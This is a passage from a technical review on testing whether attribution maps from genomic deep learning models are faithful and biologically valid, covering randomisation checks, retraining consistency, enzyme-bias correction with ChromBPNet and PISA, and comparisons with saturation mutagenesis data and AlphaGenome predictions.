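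In the original tests, plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, since its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Results were mixed for integrated gradients and gradient × input. The signed correlation with their maps from the trained network fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the outline of a bird in one photograph remained visible long after more layers had been randomised. Someone judging by eye could have taken the map for an explanation of the trained network. *Beyond Motif Localization* found that saliency patterns on DNA persisted in a similar way.

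### Retraining on shuffled labels

The second check breaks the link between sequences and labels. For a DNA classifier, the analyst shuffles the labels among the training sequences; for a profile model, whole profiles are swapped between sequences. The analyst then trains a new network of the same design, which can fit the training data only by memorising it. Adebayo and colleagues trained their networks to fit more than 95% of the shuffled training labels, while test accuracy stayed at chance. Such training usually requires turning off early stopping, because performance on held-out data will never improve. The analyst then makes maps of the same held-out sequences from both the original and the new network. If the same motifs stand out equally in both sets, the maps do not reflect anything the original network learned about binding.

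On handwritten digits, plain gradient maps changed substantially. Integrated gradients and gradient × input maps also changed, mainly in sign, but still showed the digit clearly enough that an analyst might have accepted them as legitimate.

On DNA, a map from a model trained on shuffled labels can acceptably bear some resemblance to the original map. The model may memorise particular training sequences by recognising a rare, distinctive motif in them, and a faithful map would show that motif. If the model was pretrained, shuffling the labels used for fine-tuning leaves everything learned in pretraining in place. A genomic language model could still respond to motifs after such a test, so the analyst would have to randomise the pretrained weights as well.

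### How a map can survive

Part of the resemblance can come from the similarity measure. An earlier paper by the same team, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), had claimed that random networks give maps both visually and quantitatively similar to those of trained ones. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, that paper, traced the result for integrated gradients to two choices. The team had dropped the signs of the scores, and it had counted black pixels, which always score zero against a black baseline. If two maps share a fraction $p$ of zeros and have unrelated positive scores elsewhere, their expected rank correlation is about

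$$\rho = \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}$$

When half the entries are shared zeros, $\rho$ is 0.86. With one-hot DNA, a method that multiplies by the input sets three of the four entries at every position to zero, so $p = 0.75$ and $\rho$ rises to 0.97. An analyst who compared full four-row maps without signs would therefore conclude that almost any such method ignores the weights. Using one signed score per position avoids this.

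Multiplying by the input has a second effect on images, because a bright pixel gets a larger score than a dim one with the same gradient. Sundararajan and Taly found that this alone gave unsigned scores a correlation of about 0.42 over the non-black pixels. This effect mostly disappears in DNA, where every base that is present has an input of 1. But a logo of gradient × input always shows the real sequence, even for a random network, so a reader can still find a familiar motif. Rescaling each logo to fill its panel makes this worse by hiding any fall in the total score.

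In its later paper, the team answered these objections by reporting correlations both with and without signs. It dropped the claim that integrated gradients are quantitatively unchanged but kept the warning about judging maps by eye. Sundararajan and Taly had agreed that visualisation needed more work, so little remained in dispute.

Convolutional structure can also keep a map similar after the weights are randomised. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one random filter, a ReLU and a sum. Its gradient at each pixel depends only on which nearby units are active, so flat areas get uniform scores and edges stand out. Similarly, a random filter on DNA responds identically wherever the same short string occurs. A run of As or a CACACA repeat would produce a regular pattern that stops where the repeat ends, and this pattern could stand out in maps from both trained and random networks.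 Running the check separately on sequences with few repeats would show how much of the similarity comes from repeats.

### Passing is a low bar

An attribution method can pass this check perfectly while explaining nothing. For example, a program could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator and print the output as an attribution map. Any change to the weights would then change the whole map. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove that, under certain conditions, maps with no correlation between pixels get the best possible score when the check measures similarity with SSIM, an image-similarity measure that Adebayo and colleagues used. The check therefore favours noisy methods, such as gradients.

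They also found that the randomisation check and deletion tests rank methods differently. On 1,000 photographs, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly under randomisation but clearly beat gradients and integrated gradients when the researchers replaced the highest-scoring regions with blurred copies. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023), in *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, found a similar disagreement with brain scans. Gradient-type methods did better overall in the sanity checks, while DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and LRP-type methods were more faithful when the team removed parts of the input.

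Binder and colleagues attribute part of this gap to what randomisation leaves unchanged. If a base has no effect on the output of the lower layers, randomising the layers above cannot give it one, so a faithful map should score it zero both before and after. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Suppose two groups of units, equal in size but one ten times as active as the other, feed a neuron with new random weights. If the more active group's contribution is positive, the other group's has only about a 3% chance of exceeding it. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, preserve even more. Randomising one late layer of an image network with such connections left its outputs highly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should barely have changed.

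Transformers and many convolutional DNA models have skip connections too. Recording the predictions as well as the maps at each step makes the check much easier to interpret. An unchanged map is suspect if the predictions have changed completely, but it may be right if they have also stayed the same.

The test's result also depends on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that when a picture contains one object, trained and random networks may both reasonably highlight it. They placed two pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to identify only the object from one group of classes. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one, so it passed the test. Their evidence is mainly example maps, but it is enough to show that the earlier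 failure was not inherent to the method. A DNA task in which the label depends on long runs of A could make a sound method fail the test for the same reason.

None of these critics defends an explanation that ignores the model. Yona and Greenfeld worry that the check may be too weak to separate existing methods, and Binder and colleagues recommend using it only as a pass-or-fail test. Some later work has changed its measures in response. *Playing the network backward* (2026), for example, leaves out SSIM, citing their criticism. For genomics, the check is worth running because it takes little compute and can expose a method that ignores the model, but a lower similarity score is no reason to prefer one passing method over another.

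### Shuffling the sequence instead

A shuffled-sequence control keeps the trained network but destroys the motifs in its input. The analyst makes dinucleotide-shuffled copies of a sequence, computes an attribution map for each copy and records the highest total score of any ten-base window. Suppose the best window scores 2.4 in the real sequence and at least 2.4 in 3 of 100 shuffled copies. The estimated probability that composition and noise would produce such a peak is $(3+1)/(100+1)$, or about 4%. Taking the best window from each copy accounts for the many places where a peak could appear.

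If the shuffled copies have equally tall peaks, the real map's peaks are poor evidence of a motif. The map may still be faithful, because a network that counts GC should give similar maps before and after shuffling. Peaks may also shrink after shuffling because the prediction fell, leaving less of it to share out, even if the method put the peaks in the wrong places. The analyst should use different shuffled copies for the control and for the DeepLIFT baseline.

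### Equal accuracy, different maps

A map can pass all these checks and still change when the network is retrained. Training starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. To measure repeatability, an analyst can train perhaps ten networks, map the same sequences with each, and calculate the signed correlation and top-20 overlap for every pair. It is sensible to map the sequences twice with one network first, because methods that use random baselines give different maps even when the network is unchanged.

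Networks with nearly equal test accuracy can produce attribution maps of very different quality. Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues (2022), in *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics*, trained 390 networks on 20,000 synthetic sequences with planted motifs. They kept the 327 with an AUROC of at least 0.97 and calculated a signal-to-noise ratio for each, defined as the average saliency score at planted positions divided by the average of the ten highest scores elsewhere. Across the 26 network designs, the average AUROC ranged only from 0.973 to 0.983, but the average signal-to-noise ratio ranged from 0.47 to 2.98.

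Real data have no planted positions, so Majdandzic and colleagues proposed choosing networks by how consistent their maps are. This is consistency across sequences within one network, not across training runs. Real motifs should recur in many maps, while noise should differ from one to the next. Their simpler measure takes the top 10% of scores in each sequence and counts the six-base strings found there. It then compares those frequencies $p(w)$ with the frequencies $q(w)$ in all the test sequences:

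$$D = \sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

$D$ is near zero if the high scores fall at random and rises if they repeatedly fall on the same strings. The second measure, which uses the scores more directly, averages the four corrected scores over three neighbouring positions and treats the result as a vector. It then calculates how tightly these vectors cluster in particular directions.

Majdandzic and colleagues conclude that test accuracy does not correlate with map quality and that the consistency measures follow it fairly well. The averages they published for the 26 designs give a more complicated picture. These are the correlations with signal-to-noise ratio:

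| Measure | All 26 designs | 13 with ReLU | 13 with exponential activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Six-base strings | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Clustering of directions | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.64 |

The clustering measure looks best overall largely because it separates exponential from ReLU networks, and exponential networks have much cleaner maps. Among the ReLU designs, it is almost useless for predicting map quality, whereas accuracy is fairly informative. The correlations are rough because they rest on only thirteen averages, and individual networks may behave differently. The cut-off at 0.97 also leaves little variation in accuracy, which could hide a correlation with map quality. These results suggest that accuracy is a poor guide when comparing good networks of different designs, but they don't show that it has no bearing on map quality.

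They also compared 26 existing models of chromatin accessibility, using 3,968 saliency maps for one human cell line. The most accurate model had a correlation of 0.686 between predicted and measured profiles and a clustering score of 0.257. The model with the highest clustering score, 0.613, had a correlation of only 0.557. They had no ground truth, so they checked the ranking by looking at logos, which tests plausibility. They acknowledge that a model that learns a few patterns well can score higher than one that learns many.

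### Rough functions and attempts to smooth them

One proposed cause of unstable maps is the local roughness mentioned earlier as a weakness of gradients. Suppose the right function is $g(x)$ and the network has learned

$$f(x) = g(x) + 0.01\sin(500x)$$

The prediction is off by at most 0.01, so the ripples barely reduce test accuracy. But the slope can be off by as much as 5, and another training run may put the ripples elsewhere. Nagai and colleagues attribute such roughness to noise or to benign overfitting, in which a network fits the noise in its training data without predicting worse on new data. ISM avoids this error because it compares predictions a finite step apart, and the ripples change that difference by at most 0.02. But a network's predictions can also vary erratically from one real sequence to the next.

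The 2022 experiment tested several training methods that should make a network less sensitive to small changes in its input. Input noise adds random numbers to the one-hot entries, and mixup trains on blends of two sequences and their labels. A spectral penalty limits how much each layer can amplify a change. Adversarial training trains the network on inputs with the small changes that worsen its predictions most. The table gives average signal-to-noise ratios with and without batch normalisation (BN), which rescales activations during training.

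| Training | ReLU | ReLU + BN | Exponential | Exponential + BN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.78 | 1.48 | 1.72 | 2.45 |
| Input noise | 0.94 | 0.88 | 2.49 | 2.98 |
| Mixup | 0.75 | 1.57 | 1.93 | 2.46 |
| Spectral penalty | 1.57 | 1.36 | 1.78 | 2.04 |
| Adversarial | 0.47 | not reported | 1.15 | not reported |

No training method helped in every case. The spectral penalty doubled the ratio for plain ReLU networks but did little or nothing for the others, and adversarial training made maps worse in both designs. Both methods should have helped more consistently if roughness were the whole explanation. Switching to the exponential activation improved the ratio in every row. The ReLU + BN column is the least reliable because only four standard networks and three mixup networks in it passed the accuracy cut-off.

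Smoothing can also happen after training. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from many noisy copies of the input, which would almost remove the ripple above if the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01. However, the noisy copies do not represent real DNA sequences, and the averaged gradient describes a smoothed version of the network. Majdandzic and colleagues reached similar conclusions about which networks had better maps when they used SmoothGrad or integrated gradients instead of saliency maps.

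Averaging maps over an ensemble of $m$ networks reduces errors that differ between runs. If each map has error variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two maps have correlation $r$, the average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{m}\right)$$

With $r = 0.3$, ten networks reduce the variance to 37% of its original value, and adding more networks cannot reduce it below 30%.

Evolution-inspired augmentation, as in the program EvoAug, trains the network on copies of real sequences with changes such as mutations, deletions and inversions. Training on altered DNA should also help with deletion tests, but some changes destroy a motif while the sequence keeps its old label. Nagai and colleagues describe the approach as effective in computer experiments but give no figure for its effect on maps, so the case for using it to stabilise explanations is weaker than the case for using it to train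 better models.

Maps can be perfectly repeatable without being faithful to the model or biologically valid. Ten networks trained on the same ATAC-seq data may all learn Tn5's sequence preferences and produce maps that agree because of this shared bias. An explanation method can also make the same mistake on all ten. Retraining from more random starts would not expose a shared assay bias, but training on data from a different assay would help.

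Disagreement between the maps of retrained networks is equally ambiguous, because it can come from the networks or from the explanation method. In the dataset from the discussion of ROAR, where either site A or site B is enough to identify every bound sequence, one training run may produce a network that uses only A, and another a network that uses only B. Both classify perfectly, but a faithful map would highlight only A for the first and only B for the second. Averaging the two maps would give each site half the credit, which is wrong for both networks. Removing A and B separately from each network's input would show that the networks differ. If the networks' predictions instead respond the same way to every removal, the disagreement more likely comes from the explanation method.

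## Comparing explanations with laboratory measurements

The tests so far all run on a computer, so they cannot show what a sequence does in a cell. Showing that requires changing the DNA and measuring the result. Such an experiment tests biological validity directly, but it tests the attribution map and the model together. If a map highlights a site and destroying that site in cells has no effect, either the map does not reflect how the model made its prediction or the model learned something false.

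### Working out what failed

The way to separate these is to see how the model's own prediction responds to the same edit. The analyst first makes the edit on the computer and checks that the predicted change agrees with the map, then compares the predicted change with the measured one. For a site with a high score, there are four possible results:

| Predicted change | Measured change | Most likely reading |
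|---|---|---|
| Large drop | Large drop | The map, the model and the cell agree about this edit |
| Large drop | None | The map is faithful, but the model is wrong or the assay missed the effect |
| None | Large drop | The map misreports the model and happens to match the cell |
| None | None | The map misreports the model |

The third row is easy to mistake for a success. If destroying the motif closed the chromatin in real cells, the invented GATA1 map would belong in that row, but a biologist who ran only the cell experiment would count the map as confirmed. In the last two rows, the analyst should also remove any redundant sites together before concluding that the explanation method is at fault.

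ISM passes the first step automatically, because its scores are the model's predicted changes. Benchmarks that compare predicted and measured mutation effects therefore test the model, and a good result doesn't show that a DeepLIFT map of the same model can be trusted. Agreement with laboratory measurements also doesn't show which explanation methods are more faithful to the model. SQUID, for example, agreed with the measurements better than ISM did, even though it smooths away some of what the network computes.

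A mismatch in the second step can also come from the measurement. The assay may use a different cell type from the training data, or test a sequence outside its normal surroundings. Noise also limits the agreement. If two repeats of an experiment correlate at 0.5, even a perfect prediction would correlate with either repeat at only about $\sqrt{0.5} = 0.71$.

### Measuring nearly every mutation in 21 elements

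The standard data for this comparison come from Kircher, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *Saturation mutagenesis of twenty disease-associated regulatory elements at single base-pair resolution*. They studied ten promoters and ten enhancers linked to disease, plus one enhancer that has hardly changed during evolution, all between 187 and 601 bases long. They copied these elements with an error-prone reaction that introduced fewer than one change per 100 bases, then inserted each copy into a small ring of DNA with a reporter gene and a random tag. They measured each copy's activity by dividing the amount of its tag in the RNA by the amount in the DNA, and used regression to estimate the effect of each mutation.

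The final dataset covered 31,243 mutations at 9,834 positions. Only 4,830 of them (15%) significantly changed expression, and 63% of those lowered it. Most effects were small, with a median decrease of 24% and a median increase of 20%. A correlation over all the mutations in an element therefore depends heavily on a small number of bases, and most of the rest mainly add noise.

The experiments on the LDLR promoter and the SORT1 enhancer were each repeated in full, and the results agreed very well (correlations of 0.97 and 0.96). Measurements of other elements were much noisier, and those of BCL11A, FOXE1 and one of the MYC enhancers were the least reproducible. The share of mutations that passed a lenient significance test ranged from 3% to 52% between elements, and was higher for elements with more reproducible measurements. An element may therefore have few significant mutations because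 it tolerates change, or because the experiment was too noisy to detect the mutations' effects.

The fifth Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation (CAGI5), a blind prediction contest held in 2018, used fourteen of these elements, nine promoters and five enhancers. Shigaki, Adato and colleagues (2019) report the results in *Integration of multiple epigenomic marks improves prediction of variant impact*. Seven groups received the measurements for 25% of each sequence and predicted whether each mutation in the rest raised expression, lowered it or did neither. Forcing predictions into three labels discarded information, so the organisers later asked the best three groups for continuous scores.

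| Method | Average correlation with measured effects |
|---|---|
| Best two groups, three labels | 0.32 and 0.31 |
| Same two groups, continuous scores | 0.45 and 0.45 |
| CADD, an established general-purpose variant score | 0.11 |
| deltaSVM, trained on one matched cell type | 0.38 |
| deltaSVM, many datasets combined, contest split | 0.40 |
| deltaSVM, many datasets combined, random half of the data for training | 0.56 to 0.58 |

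All three leading groups used features from neural networks such as DeepSEA, so the networks had learned something about the effects of mutations. But a correlation of 0.45 corresponds to only about 20% of the variance.

The jump in the last row comes from changing the split between training and test data. Shigaki and colleagues explain that the contest's training regions had missed important binding sites in some elements. A random split fixes that, but it also puts mutations from the same binding site in both the training and test data. A model can then do well by learning where the sites lie in these 14 elements, which wouldn't help it with a new one. The contest split better indicates how a model would perform on new elements, although the models had still trained on a quarter of each sequence.

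### AlphaGenome and the problem of scale

Models have improved since then. Avsec and colleagues report that AlphaGenome matched or beat the best competing model on 25 of 26 tests of variant effects. The exception was a splicing reporter assay, where the older specialist model Pangolin had an average precision of 0.54 and AlphaGenome 0.51. Pampari and colleagues say that the much smaller ChromBPNet is competitive with large models at predicting reporter activity.

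Avsec and colleagues ran the CAGI5 comparison in several ways. One used AlphaGenome's accessibility prediction for the matching cell type without further training. Others used a regression, fitted to the reporter data, to select from many of the model's outputs and combine them. The first is a cleaner test of explanations because its predictions aren't fitted to the reporter data. Good performance by the fitted combination doesn't show that an attribution map of any single output is biologically valid.

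These correlations are calculated within each element, so they don't show whether a score of 0.1 means the same thing in two places. *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* (2026), a single-author preprint posted in July 2026 without peer review, examined this using 20,549 variants from 15 of Kircher's elements. For each element it divided the spread of AlphaGenome's predicted expression changes by the spread of the measured effects, using the median absolute deviation for both. If the two scales matched, this ratio would be the same everywhere. Here are six of the 15 elements:

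| Element | Distance to gene start (bases) | Ratio of spreads | Rank correlation within element |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBB promoter | 47 | 5.79 | 0.46 |
| TERT promoter | 65 | 1.19 | 0.52 |
| LDLR promoter | 79 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| FOXE1 promoter | 328 | 1.80 | −0.02 |
| BCL11A enhancer | 58,414 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| SORT1 enhancer | 122,967 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

Across all 15 elements, the ratio varied 177-fold and fell with distance from the gene (rank correlation −0.80). However, this correlation mostly reflects a difference between promoters and enhancers. When calculated from the published values, it is only −0.31 among the eight promoters and −0.36 among the seven elements farther from the gene, and neither is distinguishable from zero with so few points.

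The bigger difficulty is that the two spreads measure different things. In the reporter, an enhancer sits close to a small promoter and drives it directly. AlphaGenome's score is the predicted change in the native gene's expression, and that gene may lie 100,000 bases away and have several other enhancers. A mutation could halve the enhancer's activity in the reporter but change the native gene's expression by only a few percent, so even a perfect model might have a ratio far below 1. The preprint lists this as a limitation but still concludes that the model's effects shrink with distance faster than real ones do, which would take measurements on the native genes to show.

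Pooling all the variants and ranking them by raw score separated functional from non-functional mutations barely better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.56. Rescaling each element separately raised the figure only to 0.59, and the uncertainty range for that gain included zero. Weak ranking within elements, where the correlations average only 0.24, is therefore probably a larger problem than the inconsistent scale to which the preprint attributes the result. Some of that weakness may come from the experiments and the scoring method rather than from AlphaGenome. FOXE1 and BCL11A were among the noisiest experiments, and the preprint scored each variant by its largest change across about 400 expression tracks, although the assay used one cell line.

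The preprint also examines the TERT mutation C228T, which is common in cancer and creates a new binding site. C228T had the strongest measured effect of 777 variants. AlphaGenome predicted the right direction and ranked it 14th, which is in the top 2%, although the preprint calls this a demotion. When the author submitted C228T at its position in an older version of the human genome, 115 bases away from the correct one, AlphaGenome's interface returned a score without an error, even though the stated original base wasn't at that position. Anyone comparing predictions with published measurements should check each reference base first, because a mistake like this would look like a failure of the model.

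The preprint gives good reason not to treat raw expression scores from a promoter and a distant enhancer as measures of reporter activity on the same scale. It provides much less evidence about whether AlphaGenome is wrong about the native genes.

### Distant enhancers and personal genomes

*Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters but mostly ignore distal enhancers* (Karollus, Mauermeier and Gagneur, 2023) compared predictions from earlier models, including Enformer, with the results of experiments that had altered regulatory DNA. Enformer captured much of what makes a promoter active, but it generally predicted too small an effect for enhancers far from the gene, even when they lay within its input sequence.

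For such a model, a map with almost no score at a known enhancer may still be faithful. Deleting the enhancer from the model's input would barely change the prediction, while deleting it in cells would lower expression. The two-step procedure therefore correctly identifies the model as the source of the error. Someone who skipped the first step might have blamed the explanation method or, worse, concluded that the enhancer was inactive.

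In two other 2023 papers, Sasse and colleagues and Huang and colleagues gave expression models the DNA of hundreds of people and compared the predictions with each person's measured gene activity. The models had been good at predicting which genes are more active than others, but they were poor at predicting which people have more of a given gene's RNA. For many genes, they tended to predict less RNA for the people who had more. A model can learn from the reference genome that a type of sequence accompanies active genes without learning how changing one base affects a gene's activity.

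AlphaGenome has narrowed both gaps but not closed them. Avsec and colleagues tested it on expression quantitative trait loci (eQTLs), variants statistically associated with a gene's expression across many people. AlphaGenome predicted whether a variant raises or lowers expression with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.75 for Borzoi, the previous best model. With a threshold set so that 90% of the predicted directions were right, AlphaGenome covered 41% of the eQTLs and Borzoi 19%. Accuracy still fell with distance, and the improvement beyond 35,000 bases was small. AlphaGenome was about as good as Borzoi at picking out the causal variant from others at the same distance.

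These tests measure single variants, whereas predicting a person's gene expression requires adding up the effects of many variants, each with the right sign and size. Better eQTL results are encouraging, but they don't show that the 2023 failures would disappear if someone repeated those experiments.

### How ChromBPNet separates the enzyme from the biology

Faithful maps are also useful when the fault lies in the assay. Pampari and colleagues noticed Tn5's sequence preferences in their maps of profile shape, and they used that finding to redesign the model. ChromBPNet assumes that the measured profile is the product of an enzyme profile and a biological one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

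$$\ln P_{\text{experiment}} = \ln P_{\text{enzyme}} + \ln P_{\text{biology}} + \text{constant}$$

A small network is first trained on closed regions of the genome, where few proteins bind but Tn5 still cuts occasionally. Its weights are then frozen, and a larger network is trained with the two networks' outputs combined. Because the small network already accounts for Tn5's preferences, the combined prediction improves little if the larger network learns them too. Analysts then explain only the larger network.

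This works only if the small network hasn't learned any biology. In open regions, its predictions resembled the measured profile shapes but had a correlation of −0.16 with the total number of reads. This is expected if Tn5's preferences determine where the cuts fall within a region but not how open the region is. At a site bound by CTCF, the larger network's map highlighted the CTCF motif and the small network's did not. Other teams have also run this check. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* confirmed that its enzyme model contained Tn5 motifs and no TF motifs before using it to train 1,015 ChromBPNet models.

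Pampari and colleagues also report that the correction made ATAC-seq and DNase-seq models agree more closely. This agreement is stronger evidence than a cleaner map because the two assays use enzymes with different sequence preferences, so a signal that appears in both is less likely to be an artifact of either enzyme.

### PISA: one map for every output position

The same approach is harder to apply to MNase-seq. This assay uses the enzyme MNase to digest exposed DNA, leaving the stretches of about 150 bases that are wrapped around proteins in nucleosomes. MNase prefers to cut at As and Ts. Nucleosomes cover most of the genome, so there is no obvious set of regions from which a network could learn only the enzyme's preferences.

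McAnany, Weilert and colleagues (2026), in *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models*, got around this with PISA (pairwise influence by sequence attribution), which runs DeepSHAP separately for each output position, using shuffled copies of the sequence as baselines. This gives a grid of scores $P_{i \to j}$, each the contribution of input base $i$ to the prediction at position $j$. In a heatmap of these scores, a motif that acts over a long range appears as a tall stripe, and a base that affects only its immediate surroundings appears on the diagonal.

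The grid can show effects that cancel in an ordinary map. In a model of accessibility in fly embryos, a repeat of the letters CA lowered the prediction at its own position and raised it on both sides, so its score for the total number of reads was about zero. To check this, McAnany and colleagues replaced 712 such repeats on the computer. The predicted dips flattened while the totals hardly changed, so the grid had described the model correctly. It is less certain that the dip is real, because Tn5 has a preference for CA repeats and an error in correcting for it could leave a similar dip. Editing a repeat in real embryos would be a better test.

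For MNase-seq, they trained a network on yeast data to predict the left and right ends of the DNA fragments as two separate profiles. Suppose a fragment runs from position $a$ to position $b$. A base that helps to position the nucleosome should affect both ends equally, while a base that attracts the enzyme should affect only the nearest cut. For a base $i$ close to $a$, subtracting the two scores therefore leaves the enzyme's part:

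$$P^{\text{left}}_{i \to a} - P^{\text{right}}_{i \to b} = \text{enzyme contribution at } a$$

If the base contributes 0.5 to the left end and 0.1 to the right end, then 0.1 is due to the nucleosome and 0.4 to MNase. McAnany and colleagues did this across the yeast genome, with a fixed distance of 179 bases between the ends. Shapley values add up to the prediction, so the researchers could sum the MNase contributions into an artificial profile of MNase's preferences. They trained an MNase model on that profile and then used ChromBPNet's two-stage method to learn the rest.

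To measure what bias remained, they averaged the PISA scores at each distance between input and output and looked for a spike near the cut site. Their *Supplementary Information for Positional Interpretation of Cis-Regulatory Code and Nucleosome Organization* gives these heights:

| Correction | Height of remaining spike |
|---|---|
| None | 0.87 |
| Enzyme model trained on DNA stripped of its proteins | 0.23 |
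| seqOutBias, an existing statistical tool | 0.07 |
| Enzyme model derived from PISA | 0.03 |

PISA has an advantage in this comparison, because its correction was built to remove the local scores that make up the spike. The motifs are more independent evidence. Before the correction, real motifs were mixed with many that reflected MNase's preferences. Afterwards, TF-MoDISco found patterns that biologists already knew to affect nucleosomes, including runs of As and the binding sites of the proteins Abf1 and Reb1. None of the 40 motifs in the enzyme model resembled a biological one.

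### What the reviewers questioned

In the published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer objected to describing PISA as a new interpretation tool, since it is DeepSHAP without the usual step of combining the outputs. McAnany and colleagues agreed that the algorithm is "computationally trivial" and changed the wording. PISA therefore has the same problems as DeepSHAP, including its dependence on baselines. At one yeast site, a version of PISA based on ISM found the same motif as the DeepSHAP version but much less signal across the body of the nucleosome. The team attributes this difference to many bases with small individual effects. That is plausible, but DeepSHAP error could produce a similar difference. Mutating many of those bases together would help distinguish the two explanations.

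The same reviewer said the manuscript often relied on "visual intuition", and others asked whether a few striking examples were typical. In response, the team averaged hundreds of grids from a model of TF binding in mouse stem cells. The averages confirmed that the joint motif of Oct4 and Sox2 affects binding over a wide area, while the Nanog motif acts locally.

A more technical objection was that the method assumes nucleosomes are symmetrical. If a nucleosome is partly unwrapped, its two ends may respond differently, and the subtraction would treat some biological signal as enzyme bias. McAnany and colleagues call this a definite limitation. Restricting the training data to regions with uniform fragment lengths made no visible difference, and changing the 179-base distance by less than 5 bases had little effect. With larger changes, the enzyme model began to learn the arrangement of nucleosomes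 at gene starts. Both checks used yeast, so they don't show how well the assumption holds in larger genomes.

Another reviewer suggested testing the maps on published data from fly embryos lacking Zelda, a protein that opens chromatin. Some sites where Zelda binds stay open without it, and a good map should distinguish these sites from the others. The team did a related analysis but left it out of the paper because, they said, it showed the accuracy of the model and not of PISA. They are right to separate the two, but readers who want to use the maps for biology need both the model and PISA to be accurate.

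### From a predicted motif to an edited genome

McAnany and colleagues also tested a prediction by changing the DNA of living yeast. In the promoter of the gene PHO5, a nucleosome normally covers a strong binding site for the protein Pho4. They used a search program to find up to three mutations that the model predicted would expose the site without altering it. Two of the chosen mutations created a new Abf1 motif about 20 bases away. The model predicted that this would push the nucleosome to the right, and DeepSHAP attributed nearly all the effect to the new motif. The team made the three changes with CRISPR and repeated MNase-seq. The nucleosome had moved to the right and exposed the site, while most surrounding nucleosomes had stayed in place.

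This is good evidence for the model's prediction. Biologists already knew that Abf1 positions nucleosomes, but the model also correctly predicted the place and direction of the effect for a motif that didn't exist in the natural sequence. The evidence for the explanation is slightly weaker, because the edited strain carried all three mutations. A strain with only the two that form the motif, and another with only the third, would have tested how DeepSHAP divided the credit among them.

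In the 2021 paper that introduced BPNet, the model indicated that some TFs help others bind more than those others help them, and CRISPR point mutations in mouse stem cells supported this. The later PISA grids show the same asymmetry in the model, where the Oct4-Sox2 motif contributes to predicted Nanog binding but Nanog motifs contribute almost nothing to predicted Oct4 binding.

### Choosing which predictions to test

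The original manuscript on PISA described only the successful PHO5 edit. A reviewer asked how many designs the team had tried, and the published version includes two more. One behaved as predicted, but for the other the model wrongly predicted a stable nucleosome. A fourth design could not be tested because the CRISPR editing failed. Two successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate from about 9% to 99%, and all three designs were for the same promoter. The added results still show that the model can fail, which the original manuscript did not.

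Testing only the best-looking cases overstates reliability even when every experiment is sound. Suppose a set of maps highlights 1,000 sites, and experiments would confirm them at these rates:

| Score | Number of sites | Share that experiments would confirm |
|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 90% |
| Medium | 250 | 50% |
| Low | 700 | 10% |

A team that tests 20 high-scoring sites will confirm about 18 and may report that the maps are 90% accurate, although the accuracy across all highlighted sites is 24%. Selecting sites by appearance makes the overestimate worse, because researchers tend to pick sites that match a familiar motif near a well-studied gene, where other evidence already suggests an effect.

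The remedy is to draw sites at random within each score level and weight the results by the size of the level. If level $h$ contains $N_h$ of the $N$ sites and experiments confirm a share $\hat p_h$ of its sample, the overall estimate is

$$\hat p = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat p_h$$

With 20 random sites from each level in this example, the estimate would usually fall within about 11 percentage points of 24%. The separate rates are often more useful than the overall rate, since a biologist can use them to judge how much to trust a site with a given score. The sample should also include sites that the maps did not highlight, because otherwise the team cannot estimate how many real sites the maps miss. Ideally, the team settles the list of sites and what will count as confirmation before running any experiments.

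Saturation mutagenesis avoids this problem within an element because it tests nearly every base, regardless of its score. But Kircher and colleagues had to choose which elements to test, and they mostly chose well-studied ones with known disease mutations and a working reporter assay. *varCADD*, which describes a set of variant scores, notes that such data represent few places in the genome, and it uses newer reporter experiments on variants from across the genome. A model's success on the TERT promoter is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed on a little-studied enhancer, where biologists depend most on the map because they have the least other information.

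## Why biologists and clinicians may withhold trust

Biologists and clinical geneticists need different things from an attribution map. A biologist wants a mechanism worth testing. If the map suggests that a mutation destroys a GATA1 site, the biologist can test this by editing the site, and a wrong map wastes some money and a few months. A clinician has to decide about one patient, usually without such an experiment, and must be able to justify the decision to the patient, to colleagues and perhaps to a court.

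An attribution map that is right about half the time can be useful to a biologist who knows that rate and can run the follow-up experiment cheaply. The same map would be a poor reason for a clinician to tell a patient that a mutation caused a disease. Biologists and clinicians both have grounds to doubt even a model with high test accuracy, because accuracy alone can't show whether the model learned GC content or an enzyme's preferences.

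### How biologists check explanations at present

Most published papers give biologists little help in judging how often maps are right. Alongside their audit of five transcription factors, Zhou and colleagues surveyed 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025 that used explanation methods. Of these, 86% used only one method, and nearly half relied on visual inspection. Only 2.81%, or about 100 papers, checked an explanation with a laboratory experiment. Most papers showed one to three successes and typically didn't report whether the researchers had looked at other examples.

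Visual inspection is weak evidence, partly because people notice the matches they expect and dismiss the rest as noise. It also misses small errors. A peak 15 bases from the true binding site can look right in a figure, but a biologist who mutated the bases under the peak would leave the site intact.

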